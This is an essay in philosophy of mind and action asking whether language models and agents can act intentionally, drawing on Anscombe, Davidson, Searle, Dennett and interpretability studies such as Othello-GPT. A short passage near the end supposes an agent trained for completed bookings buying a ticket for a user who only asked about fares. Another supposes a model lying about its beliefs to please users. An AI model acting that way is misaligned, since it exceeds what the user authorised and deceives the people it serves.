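# Can an AI model act intentionally, or simulate doing so?

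## Two meanings of “intentional”, and how a language model comes to act

To act intentionally is, roughly, to act on purpose, for a reason and with an outcome in view. Philosophers have developed this idea mainly for human beings, with some attention to animals. The question now arises for machines because developers build language agents, programs in which a language model (a system that generates text) can operate a browser, run code or spend money. Suppose someone tells such an agent to book a train to Leeds tomorrow morning for under £40. The agent searches a rail company's site, compares fares and buys a seat on the 8:15 for £32, and the ticket arrives by email.

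The agent helped cause the purchase, but that doesn't settle whether it bought the ticket intentionally, since many things cause changes without doing anything on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* begins with a fire burning a log. The fire is active, but a cat stalking a bird acts in a sense in which the fire does not, and a long tradition holds that people who make a phone call or knit a sweater do something more than the cat, because they exercise reason. When someone raises her arm, the arm goes up, and Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains of her action once we take that movement away. We can ask a similar question about the ticket. A simple script that buys a seat on the 8:15 every weekday also produces a charge and a booking, but few people would say the script intends to buy the seat. What would the language agent need, to act intentionally, that the script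 lacks?

Whether an action is intentional depends partly on how one describes it. In an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. Davidson counted these as one action under three descriptions, and the man acts intentionally only under the first two. A language agent likewise sends a string of characters to a server, buys a ticket, and perhaps sets off a fraud alert at the user's bank. It could buy the ticket on purpose without setting off the alert on purpose.

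### Aboutness and purpose

“Intentional” also has a technical meaning, which writers on AI easily confuse with the everyday one. Philosophers use “intentionality” to mean the power of a mind or a mental state to be about something. For example, a belief that the 8:15 train goes to Leeds is about that train. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874. He thought it distinguished everything mental from everything physical, since someone who loves must love something, and someone who judges must affirm or deny something. The object of a mental state need not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* points out that Cleopatra can only kiss a Caesar who exists, but people can admire Sherlock Holmes, who doesn't.

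An intention is only one kind of state that has intentionality. Beliefs, hopes and fears have it too, because each is about something, and the entry on intentionality in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) describes the link with intending as merely “peripheral”. Nobody can intend without intending something, so a system with no states that are about anything has no intentions. But a thing can be about something without intending anything, as a printed timetable is about trains, at least in the sense that people read it that way. If researchers found that a language model represents Leeds, or the price of a ticket, they would have learned something about what its states are about, but they would still not know whether the model had bought anything on purpose.

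### Three uses of “intention”

The everyday notion needs some sorting of its own. Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), the book that founded the modern philosophy of action, began from three ways in which people speak of intention. All of them have a possible counterpart in the booking:

- *Intention for the future.* While it is still searching, the agent is set on buying the 8:15 once the site confirms the fare.
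- *Intentional action.* The agent buys the ticket on purpose, and does not hit “buy” when it was trying to hit “compare”.
- *The intention with which one acts.* The agent buys the ticket in order to get the user to Leeds by ten.

These can occur separately. Someone can intend to write a book review without having opened the book yet, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives as an example of “pure intending”. Someone can also wave an arm intentionally without having planned to, which led John Searle to distinguish a prior intention from an “intention in action” that is present during the act. And people do some things intentionally for no particular reason, with no further intention. So a researcher who finds a plan inside a model before it acts has found a possible intention for the future, but still has to show that the plan guided what the model then did.

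Anscombe thought it implausible that the word simply had different senses here, and much of the later literature tries to explain what its uses have in common. Davidson started from the beliefs and desires that cause an action, Michael Bratman from commitment to a plan, and Anscombe from the agent's answer to the question “Why?”.

### Direction of fit

Anscombe also told a story that philosophers have used ever since to distinguish intentions from beliefs. A man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. The two lists could be identical. If the shopper's list says butter and he comes home with margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd to fix it by changing “butter” to “margarine” on his list. But if the detective's list says butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the list, and the detective should correct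 it. Beliefs are meant to match the world, while intentions are meant to make the world match them. Michael Thompson's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the modern name for this difference, “direction of fit”.

The same story applies to the train booking. Suppose the agent's working notes contain the line “8:15 to Leeds, £32”, but the confirmation email shows the 8:45. The mistake is in the notes if the line is a record of the purchase, and in the purchase if the line states what the agent was to do. We can only tell which by seeing how the system uses the line, for instance whether it responds to the mismatch by editing its notes or by cancelling the ticket and trying again.

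Even the second result would not prove an intention. Anscombe remarked that the list has the same relation to the shopping even if the man's wife wrote it, though it then serves as an order. A line in the agent's notes might likewise only repeat the user's order.

Some philosophers reject the idea of direction of fit. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, argues that the two directions are not mirror images. A false belief should be given up whatever it is about, but there is no moral sense in which the world should change to satisfy someone's desire to commit a murder out of curiosity. Frost also denies that Anscombe held the theory others took from her. On this reading, she was comparing a mental state, belief, with an event, a performance, and each has its own standard of correctness. If Frost is right, theories that sort mental states into two classes by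 direction of fit face a problem. The story still supports the simpler point that a mismatch is sometimes a mistake in the record and sometimes a mistake in the action.

### Predicted, wanted, intended

Two neighbours of intention need keeping separate from it, especially where the system in question learned its trade by predicting text.

- *Predicted:* the passenger expects the 8:15 to be crowded.
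- *Wanted:* she would like the sun to shine in Leeds.
- *Intended:* she is going to be on that train, and has set an alarm.

The same sentence can express a prediction or an intention. “I'm going to miss the train” is a prediction based on evidence when said by a passenger in a taxi stuck in traffic, but it expresses an intention when said by someone who has decided, for a reason, to stay for lunch. Anscombe distinguished the two by the justification a speaker could give, rather than relying on an intuitive sense of the difference. When a language model outputs “I will now buy the 8:15”, the sentence may simply be a likely continuation of that kind of transcript. It may also express a state that goes on to guide the purchase, and nothing obvious prevents it from being both.

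Intending to do something requires more than wanting to, because a person can want to do it without having decided to. For example, she can want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist can clean them, but do nothing about seeing one until she intends to go.

The standard case of a foreseen but unintended effect is a man whose job is to pump water into a house. He discovers that the water is poisoned but keeps pumping because that is what he is paid to do. He foresees the harm to the household but neither wants nor intends it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he still poisons them intentionally, which would mean that people can do intentionally what they did not intend. Anscombe held that his answer, that he did not care and was only doing his job, is not the kind that marks an action as intentional, though she also asked whether a man can determine his intentions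 just by saying what they are. The language agent faces a mild version of this case whenever it takes the last cheap seat and leaves the next customer to pay more.

### From predicted text to a purchase

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability for every token that could come next. In the first stage of training, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and nudge the weights so as to reduce the average of

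−log *p*(actual next token | preceding tokens).

This quantity is small when the network gave a high probability to the token that followed. After "The next train to Leeds departs at", a well-trained network puts most of its probability on times of day. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the network again.

Between input and output, the network computes layers of intermediate numbers called activations. The weights normally stay fixed during a booking, but the activations differ from token to token, so a researcher looking for something like a current belief or plan would start with the activations.

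After this stage, a network will continue any sort of text, and might follow a request for a train ticket with three more requests from the same imaginary customer. Developers therefore train it further on sample conversations, and then commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback: people compare pairs of answers, developers fit a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and they change the network's weights so that its answers score better. They also use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as writing code that has to pass a test. Reinforcement learning favours text that gets a result, rather than text that resembles what people wrote, as prediction training does. This seems to be a step towards behaviour with an outcome in view, but a trainer can select behaviour for its results without the network representing those results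 or aiming at them.

Many models also generate a chain of thought, which is text that works through the problem before the answer, for example: “The 7:40 costs £51, which is over the limit. The 8:15 is £32.” This text becomes part of the network's input, so it can affect the choice that follows, but it may not accurately describe what caused that choice.

All of this is still only text. An ordinary program around the network turns it into deeds, in a loop:

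1. The program gives the network the user's request and a description of the available tools, say one function that searches fares and another that buys a ticket.
2. The network generates text in a fixed format, naming the purchase function and filling in the train and the card.
3. The program recognises the format and sends the order to the rail company's server, which charges the card.
4. The program adds the server's reply to the text and runs the network again, until the network generates a closing message to the user.

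The third step distinguishes a model that buys a ticket from one that tells a story about buying it, since both may generate much the same words. The fourth distinguishes the agent from the weekday script. If the 8:15 has sold out, the reply will show it, and the network's next call may be for the 8:45. Acting on purpose probably requires this kind of sensitivity to results, but it is hardly enough, since a thermostat responds to results too.

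### Which thing is the agent?

In “The agent bought the ticket”, “the agent” could refer to at least three things. It could be the network, the simulated character (the “I” in “I've booked your seat”), or the whole system, which includes the network, the program around it, the stored text and the tools. Of these, only the whole system can charge a card.

It is easy to confuse the network with the character, because most people only ever meet one character per product. Keeling and Street (2026) explain in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that developers and users can specify a character in an opening instruction, and that further training can give a network a default one. But one network can produce very different speakers. For *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers asked Google's model Gemma 2 27B to play a judge. It answered as “Judge LawBot”,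 an AI that emulates a judge and cannot give real legal advice. When they steered the model away from its default assistant character and made the same request, it began its reply with “I am the gavel”. These replies prove little about minds, but they show that a fact about the speaker need not be a fact about the network.

Philosophers disagree about whether the character exists. According to Keeling and Street, Jonathan Birch considers a lasting companion or assistant in a chat an illusion, because each step of the conversation is a separate processing event, perhaps in Vancouver, then Virginia, then Texas, and only the written record carries over. Keeling and Street instead locate the character in the exchange between user and model, where it could survive a change of machine. They think it plausible that such a character has beliefs, desires and intentions. Their case depends on a theory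 that links having a mind to being predictable in terms of mental states, and they leave open whether that theory is true.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2026) argues that people talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. He calls this entity a “quasi-agent”, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. It includes more than the model's weights but need not include any tools.

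Showing that one candidate has or lacks an intention does not settle the question for the others. If a model writes a scene in which a swindler resolves to buy a ticket with a stolen card, the swindler has an intention in the story, while the network has only generated a description of it. The assistant's line "I want to find you the cheapest fare" is also, in the first instance, a character's line. Showing that the network or the whole system has a matching state would take evidence from activations or behaviour. A system that keeps the text of every step so far may stick to a plan until the ticket arrives, even if the network's weights hold no trace of this user or journey, so people also err when they judge the whole system by its weights alone.

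## Whether a model's internal states are about anything

An intention has to be about something, so the quickest way to deny that a language agent intends anything is to deny that its internal states are about anything. Its network turns numbers into other numbers, and perhaps those numbers are about trains only in the way a printed timetable is, because people interpret them that way.

A train timetable is about trains only because of the people who print and read it, which philosophers call *derived intentionality*. A passenger's belief that the 8:15 goes to Leeds seems to be about the train whether or not anyone interprets it, which is called *original intentionality*. The objection is that a language model has at most derived intentionality.

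### The Chinese room

The classic argument that a model's internal states aren't about anything is much older than today's language models. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, so the characters are just “meaningless squiggles” to him, but he has rules in English for matching them with other characters by shape. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules and passes back characters that they read as good answers. They might take him for a native speaker, but he still wouldn't understand a word. Searle argues that a computer running a question-answering program does nothing more than he does, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

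Searle later set the argument out in steps:

1. Programs are purely formal. They specify what to do with symbols of a given shape, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents, since thoughts are about things.
3. Handling symbols by their form is not enough, by itself, to produce contents.
4. So running a program is not enough, by itself, to produce a mind.

The room is meant to support the third step. If handling symbols were enough for understanding, the man would understand Chinese, but he doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle was arguing more broadly against functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of its causal role, whatever material plays that role. He did not object to "weak AI", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains as the view that computers only simulate thought,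 but that the simulation is useful, as it is with the weather.

Training sets a language model's weights, so nobody writes a rule book for it, but the argument still applies. Given enough time and paper, a person could do the network's calculations by hand and arrive at "8:15" without learning that the calculations had to do with trains.

One response, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that he contained the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle also found it ridiculous that a man and some bits of paper should together understand what the man does not, and he objected that if information processing were enough for a mind,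 his stomach would have one, because we can describe digestion as information processing.

The answer about memorising is weaker than it looks. A whole can lack a property that one of its parts has. A house isn't made of glass, for example, though its windows are. Similarly, a system the man has memorised might understand Chinese even if he, the English speaker, does not. His ignorance is therefore poor evidence that the system doesn't understand, though this doesn't show that any such system does.

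Defenders of the robot reply concede that a program in a closed room understands nothing, but they argue that if it were put in a robot with cameras and arms, its symbols would have causal connections with the things they stand for. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from a camera, and some that he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this, and to him they are only more characters. He added that anyone who makes this reply has given up the claim he was attacking, that a program is enough for a mind. This is a fair point, but it has little force against a language agent that reads live fares and charges a card, because the agent already has some connections with the world. We can't learn whether they are the right connections by asking the man in the room.

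### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett thought Searle was demanding an inner ingredient that people don't have either. He started from how we predict behavior. We could try to predict a chess computer's moves from the physics of its circuits, which is hopeless in practice, or from its design, if we know how its program works. We can also take what Dennett called the *intentional stance*. We assume that the machine is rational and work out what it ought to believe, given its information, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. Then we predict that it will do whatever would best satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, repeat Dennett's example that it is easier to predict the next move by saying that the program "wants" to protect its queen than by describing its code.

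The booking agent suits this treatment. We expect it to skip any train that costs more than the user's limit, and to try a later one if the 8:15 sells out. Those predictions would be hard to derive from the agent's weights.

Freire and colleagues treat the intentional stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about what the system is really like. Dennett made the stronger claim that to be a believer just is to be a system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and in great variety. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this kind of view interpretationism. They say that a good explanation in terms of beliefs and desires makes predictions that are accurate, cover many different circumstances, and are easy to work out. Explaining an apple's fall by its "desire" to reach the ground fails the second test, because we have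 no independent way of saying when the apple has that desire. Explaining a person's behaviour by her desire for coffee passes, because it also predicts that she won't want another after her third cup.

Critics object that the intentional stance also fits thermostats. A thermostat "believes" that the room is cold, "wants" it warmer, and turns on the boiler. The computer scientist John McCarthy said that thermostats have beliefs, and Searle took this as proof that this way of thinking was badly mistaken. Dennett accepted the thermostat as a very poor sort of believer. He thought that if we gave it more senses and more ways of heating a house, there would be no single point at which it became a real believer.

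Lederman and Mahowald's criteria allow a stricter answer. A thermostat is so simple that attributing beliefs to it saves no effort and doesn't help us predict anything more. The same is true of the weekday script, while the booking agent plausibly meets the criteria. Lederman and Mahowald don't expect better tools for inspecting networks to change this, just as neuroscience hasn't shown that people lack beliefs. The drawback is that whether something has beliefs depends partly on how hard it is to explain in other ways, which is odd.

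Dennett also rejected the distinction between original and derived intentionality, and argued against it using the example of a vending machine. In the United States, the machine enters a certain state when someone inserts a quarter, though a metal slug of the right size can trigger the same state by mistake. If someone ships the machine to Panama and its owners use it for quarter-balboas, which are the same size, the state is then about quarter-balboas, and a quarter would trigger it by mistake. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so what the state is about must depend on the job people give the machine.

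Everyone agrees that the machine's intentionality is derived from its owners. Dennett claimed that ours is derived too, from natural selection. On his view, our states are about food and predators because of the jobs they did for our ancestors, and no further fact inside our heads settles what they are about. If he is right, the fact that a language model's intentionality is derived is no objection to it. A defender of Searle can reply that each of us knows what we are thinking about without consulting our evolutionary history, and that we have more reason to believe this than to believe a theory on which it is an illusion.

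### The grounding problem

If Dennett is right that what a state is about depends on its job and surroundings, a model trained only on text might still have the wrong surroundings. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, connect this worry with Stevan Harnad's *grounding problem* of 1990, which holds that nobody could learn what words mean from a dictionary alone, because every entry leads only to more words. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models with a story about an octopus, which Williams (2025) retells in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*. The octopus taps an undersea cable between two stranded English speakers, learns the patterns in their messages, and then answers one of them in the other's place. It has never connected the word “coconut” with a coconut,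 so it seems that nothing in the octopus can be about coconuts.

Whether the octopus story is convincing depends on what makes a state represent something. The simplest theory, the informational account, is that a state represents whatever reliably causes it. A model's states would then need some causal link to trains and cities to represent them. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think they have one. Grindrod (2024) reports their argument in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. A model is connected to Birmingham through what people have written about the city, but we are also connected to Aristotle through old texts, and we can think about him. Williams is less sure, because people often write about things that are absent, past or made up, which makes the word "coconut" a poor sign that there is a coconut nearby. A language agent is better placed, because the figure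 in the rail server's reply varies with the fare.

The informational account has trouble explaining mistakes. If flies usually set off a state in a frog's brain, but bees sometimes do too, then the state carries the information "fly or bee", and the frog is never wrong. But a belief about the 8:15 has to be capable of being false. Millière and Buckner therefore add that the system must use the information, and that there must be something the state is *supposed* to track.

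### A map inside the network

Another theory explains representation by shared structure. A railway map represents a railway partly because the relations between the dots mirror the relations between the stations. Researchers have found many such correspondences in language models. In work that Williams describes, Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that a network's activations for colour words tend to be more alike when the colours look more alike, and Gurnee and Tegmark found that activations for historical events line up with the order of the events.

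Correspondences can arise by chance, though. The distances between points in a frog's patterns of brain activity might happen to mirror the distances between some asteroids, but the frog would not be representing asteroids. Williams therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence. Its later processing must respond to the internal structure, and its success must depend on how closely that structure matches what it is supposed to represent.

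The clearest evidence that a model's internal states can be about something comes from a small network called Othello-GPT. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it only on transcripts of moves in Othello, a game in which players place discs on a board and flip their opponent's. As Millière and Buckner recount, researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a feature from a network's activations, and found that it could recover the state of the board. That information might have played no role in the network's predictions, so the researchers changed the activations to “flip” a single square. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the rules for the altered board, even though the transcript was the same.

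So Othello-GPT did have something like a map of the board, and used it. Later research suggests that it tracked the game with a large "bag of heuristics", some of which conflict, rather than a single, consistent method. A map like this is patchy, but it can still be about the board. It matters more that Othello is a tiny closed world and that its transcripts fix the position of every disc, whereas ordinary text leaves much about the things it mentions unspecified.

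Experiments on general language models give weaker results. Williams discusses one by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024). They identified a list of numbers that a model adds to its activations when it answers "Warsaw" to a question about Poland's capital. Adding the same numbers while the model was processing "China" could produce "Beijing". Often the change only made the right capital more likely, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a probe to find where a model's activations seemed to encode the latitude and longitude of cities. When they pushed the activations away from a city's true position, the model got worse at naming the city's country.

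Even here the model might be relying on a map of how people use words, which resembles the world because people mostly write about the world. That map would differ from real geography in places, since people probably write "Australia" near "Sydney" more often than near "Canberra". Williams proposes adjusting a model's activations to fit either the real capitals or the word patterns more closely, and seeing which helps more. Chen and colleagues tested only the fit with real geography.

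The test also needs a standard of success, which depends on whether the model is supposed to answer the question correctly or predict what people would write. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard. "Warsaw" would then be the wrong answer to "What is the capital of Poland?" but still a good prediction of what people would write.

### What a state is for

On the third theory, a state represents what it has the function of tracking, and it gets this function from its history. Frogs shoot out their tongues because doing so helped their ancestors catch flies, so a frog that shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt has made a mistake. Training could give a language model's states their functions, as evolution did for the frog's.

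The first stage of training favours a false sentence if that is what people usually write. Williams concludes that a model with only this training has the task of producing likely text, though it might use a map of the world to do so. Human feedback differs because people mark down false or unhelpful answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière also think that this kind of training can give a model's states the job of tracking the world. If so, a model doesn't need a camera or a body to represent things outside language.

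Grindrod objects that the first stage of training accounts for most of what impresses us about these models, so it would be odd if a “relatively marginal” later step determined whether their states are about anything. But it isn't clear why the training that makes a model impressive must also make its states about something. The later stages have also become less marginal since 2024. Millière and Buckner describe one that teaches the most advanced models to generate a chain of thought before they answer. If developers also reward an agent only when a booking goes through, they select its internal states for their effect on bookings, regardless of how its sentences sound.

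*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, makes a rival proposal that ignores training history. On this view, if people deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them is its function, and the network's parts have the function of doing whatever helps with that, even if the engineers don't know what the parts do. Roman builders wanted concrete that would survive seawater. They didn't know that certain minerals in it formed tiny plates that resist fractures, but forming those plates was still the minerals' function.

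This makes it easy to say that some state of the booking agent is about fares. But the function comes from the intentions of developers and users, which looks like derived intentionality again, and Searle could accept all of it. Lederman and Mahowald point out an awkward result of a similar proposal about the meaning of a model's words. If one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another builds the same model as a chatbot, only the second team's model would produce meaningful text.

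### Libraries and librarians

A language model's text might be about something even if the model's internal states are not. Lederman and Mahowald ask whether language models are like libraries, which pass on what people have written, or like librarians, who have beliefs, desires and intentions of their own. They call the first view bibliotechnism and begin by defending it. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a photocopier, the copy is about Shakespeare, although nobody meant to make it. Unlike a photocopier, a language model generates new sentences, but it takes the words from human text and combines them in ways that depend on how people combine them intelligibly. Its sentences can therefore inherit their meaning from human text, unlike marks that the wind happens to blow into the shape of a sentence.

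New names are harder to explain in this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure and describe him under an invented name. It described "Marion Starlight", a recognisable Robespierre who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed. If no text in the training data uses that name for Robespierre, the model can't have inherited the name's reference from that data. On a standard theory, giving something a new name requires an intention to refer to it. Lederman and Mahowald don't think this intention belongs to the person who wrote the prompt, because the name would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had produced the same prompt. They conclude that such cases are some evidence that models have intentions, at least as interpretationists understand them.

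The evidence is modest, because anyone who doubts that the model has intentions can also doubt that “Marion Starlight” refers to anyone until a reader works out who it is. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with that view.

On Grindrod's view, a language model uses words meaningfully without having any mental states. He borrows Gareth Evans's distinction between the "producers" of a name, who deal directly with the thing it names and can add to what the community knows about it, and its "consumers", who only draw on that information. We are all consumers of the name "Aristotle", and we still use it to talk about Aristotle. Grindrod suggests that a language model is a consumer of every name it uses. He reaches a similar result from Ruth Millikan's theory that words survive because they do a job for speakers and hearers, and that a particular use has meaning when this job helps to explain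 why the word appeared. A model's words may meet this condition, because training has made the model sensitive to how people use them, whereas letters that an ant traces in the sand by chance do not.

Grindrod's view does less to settle the question of intention than it seems to, because "I will buy the 8:15" could be a perfectly meaningful sentence with no intention behind it. A language agent complicates this a little. Its own notes, even if their meaning is borrowed, go back into the network and can help determine what it buys, much as a person's memory would.

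### The sceptical case

Freire and colleagues reviewed the literature on anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human qualities in other things, and found no strong evidence that AI systems have intentionality. They think fluent text produces "linguistic pareidolia", in which we see a mind behind the text much as we see faces in clouds. Users saw a mind even in ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, so the impression proves little, and better models might only make the illusion stronger.

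Skeptics accept that networks develop structured internal states, citing the Othello experiment. But they point out that a probe can find information the network never uses, and that two networks can have similar internal geometry while responding to different features of their input. They add that whatever a language model represents, it learned by predicting text, without a body, a social life or any practice of checking what is true.

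The point about impressions is right, but it has no bearing on experiments that change a network's activations. Those experiments answer the worry about unused information, at least for the networks and features tested so far. The point about geometry is harder to dismiss, since it resembles Williams's doubt about whether the map represents the world or word habits. The complaint about text prediction applies to a model that has completed only its first stage of training, but less well to an agent that developers have also trained by rewarding the results of its actions.

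### Intention with and without aboutness

If a model's states can be about things, the model meets one of several conditions for intention. Othello-GPT's map is more like the detective's list in Anscombe's story than the shopper's, because it records the state of the board, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the network aims to bring about any particular state. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that whether such representations amount to beliefs is a further question.

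What a model can intend also depends on what its internal states are about. If they are only about words, the most it could intend is to produce certain words. The booking agent might then send the rail company a string of characters intentionally but buy a ticket unintentionally, just as Davidson's man alerted the burglar without meaning to. To buy the ticket intentionally, the agent would need a state about buying the ticket.

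If a model's internal states aren't about anything, the agent intends nothing, and "it was trying to find a cheap fare" is a figure of speech, like saying that water seeks its own level. Any intention behind the line "8:15 to Leeds" in its notes would be the user's. The agent would still get the ticket, and we could still predict what it will do by pretending that it has goals.

Someone who thinks a model's states have only derived intentionality, not original intentionality, can agree with Searle that this is not enough for the model to have intentions. Or they can agree with Dennett that people's intentionality is also derived, in which case the model might still have intentions, depending on what else its states do.

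## Acting because of what one believes and wants

Even if the booking agent has internal states about trains and fares, it might not have bought the ticket on purpose, because those states may have had nothing to do with why it paid the fare. In 1963 Donald Davidson proposed that people act intentionally when a belief and a desire cause them to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this causal theory as possibly the most widely accepted account of intentional action.

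In the encyclopedia's example, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Davidson called such a pair of states a *primary reason*. The first state can be any that favours an outcome, such as a desire, a goal or a value, and philosophers call these states *pro-attitudes*. On Davidson's account, the pair must *rationalise* the trip, by showing what Larry saw in going, and must also *cause* it.

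### Having a reason and acting for it

The second requirement separates the reason Larry acted for from reasons he merely had. Suppose he also wanted a bottle of cream soda and knew that Gus sells it, but went only for the haircut. Both pairs of states make the trip look sensible, so that doesn't show which pair he acted on. Davidson's answer is that only the haircut pair caused him to go.

Some philosophers thought it was confused to say that wants cause actions. A. I. Melden argued that a cause and its effect must be logically independent, but that wanting to signal a turn and intentionally signalling one are not, because a driver who didn't want to signal would not count as intentionally signalling. Davidson replied that two things can be separate even when we describe one in terms of the other, its cause. A burn is only a sunburn if the sun caused it, but the sun and the burn are still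 separate.

Others accept Davidson's distinction but explain it without causes. For example, Mary eats asparagus, which is both healthy and delicious. If she would have eaten it even if it had no taste, but not if it were unhealthy, then she ate it for her health. They say that such facts rest on the purpose of her action, not on a causal relation between her mental states and her movements. The dispute matters less for studying a machine than it might seem, since both sides can start by changing the possible reasons and checking whether the action changes.

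*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) gives a version of this test for causes. When I raise my arm, my intention to vote yes makes the difference if I wouldn't have raised my arm without that intention, and would still have raised it with that intention in slightly different circumstances.

Suppose the booking agent writes "The 8:15 is £32, which is under the limit" and buys that ticket. The 8:15 was also first in the search results. Perhaps the network tends to pick whatever comes first, in which case the agent had a good reason to buy the ticket but didn't act for that reason. To test this, we could raise the fare to £55 and leave the train at the top of the list. If the agent still buys the ticket, the low fare wasn't why it chose the 8:15. If it doesn't, the fare matters, but we would still need to show that a state favouring cheap tickets explains this.

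### Caused in the wrong way

Davidson himself raised the best-known problem for his account. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands shake and he loosens his grip. His belief and desire rationalise letting go and cause it, yet he doesn't let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*.

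The chain can also go wrong after the person has acted. In another of Davidson's cases, a man shoots at someone he wants to kill and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man fired on purpose, but it would be odd to say he killed the victim on purpose, at least in the way he meant to.

The obvious repair is to require that the belief and desire cause the action *in the right way*, but it is hard to say what that way is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts. One requires an intention to cause the movement immediately, with no attack of nerves in between. Another requires the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. The climber's slip fails this condition because his hands would have slipped in the same way if the rope had been stickier or if he had noticed a safety latch. Harry Frankfurt required that something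 guide the movement throughout. For the case of the pigs, a promising condition is that events roughly follow the agent's plan. Davidson doubted that anyone could complete the analysis.

Deviant chains can occur in machines too. Suppose the booking agent has the goal of getting the user's money back and a correct record of how to cancel a ticket. While weighing whether to cancel, it writes the cancellation command in its notes as an example. The surrounding program, which scans the text for commands, runs the example and cancels the ticket. The goal and the record rationalise the cancellation and helped to cause it, but the agent had not yet decided to cancel.

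We have a rough sense of how wanting something normally leads a person to do it, and the climber's shaking hands are an obvious departure from that. We have no such sense for a neural network, because the same kind of arithmetic produces every token, sensible or disastrous, and looking for the immediate cause only leads to the last layer of activations. Which token comes out also depends partly on chance. If the network gives "8:15" a probability of 95% but "8:45" is drawn, it is unclear whether the agent chose the later train or made a slip.

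Sensitivity and guidance are more useful because researchers can test for them, by checking whether the agent cancels the 8:45 when it sees the confirmation and whether it would have bought a different ticket if the fares had been different. But a thermostat would also meet both conditions, so they can only supplement Davidson's requirement of a belief and a pro-attitude.

### What a model's goal might be

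It is easy to pick the wrong thing as a language model's pro-attitude, because people use the word "goal" for at least three things.

- *The training objective* is the score that training improves, such as how well the network predicts the next token.
- *The goal in the prompt* is an instruction, such as "Book a train to Leeds for under £40".
- *A goal the system represents* is a state inside the system that stands for an outcome and steers the system towards it.

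Davidson's account requires a pro-attitude, such as a desire, and only a goal the system represents could be one. A network needn't aim at its training objective, just as few people eat in order to have descendants, even though evolution favoured ancestors who left more of them. The prompt is evidence of what the user wants, like the list from the shopper's wife in Anscombe's story, but it doesn't show whether the system wants it too.

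Training might still produce goals indirectly. List argues that a system trained only to minimise prediction error could develop states that work as beliefs, because an accurate map of the world helps with prediction, and thinks the same could be true of other mental states. Whether this has happened is largely an empirical matter. Goals produced by training can also differ from what the user wants. For example, an agent rewarded for each completed booking might acquire a tendency to complete bookings, and buy a ticket for a user who only asked about fares.

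### Are a model's dispositions stable enough?

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are fairly confident that language models represent the world, but much less sure that the models have robust dispositions to act, which nearly every theory of belief and desire also requires. They quote Robert Stalnaker, who defined belief and desire in terms of each other. On his account, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. A system that behaved too haphazardly would then have neither beliefs nor desires, however well it represented the world.

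Goldstein and Levinstein don't think it is a serious worry that a model can only produce text. Google's PaLM-E connected a language model to a robotic limb that could fetch a bag of crisps, and we can easily imagine a person with beliefs and desires who did nothing but type. They also cite experiments in which models played bargaining games. One version of ChatGPT tended to make more generous offers after it had played the side that receives them, which suggests that it adjusted its strategy based on earlier play.

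They take instability more seriously. A small change in a prompt's wording can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as taking various means to a single end. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may be behind all the different outputs, and the model may be lying about what it believes when it contradicts itself.

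The first reply fits the booking agent quite well. Buying a ticket takes a few minutes, and Davidson's account only requires that the belief and the pro-attitude exist and cause the action during that time. The second reply could explain almost anything a chatbot outputs, because almost any output could please somebody. We would need to know in advance what this goal would make the model do.

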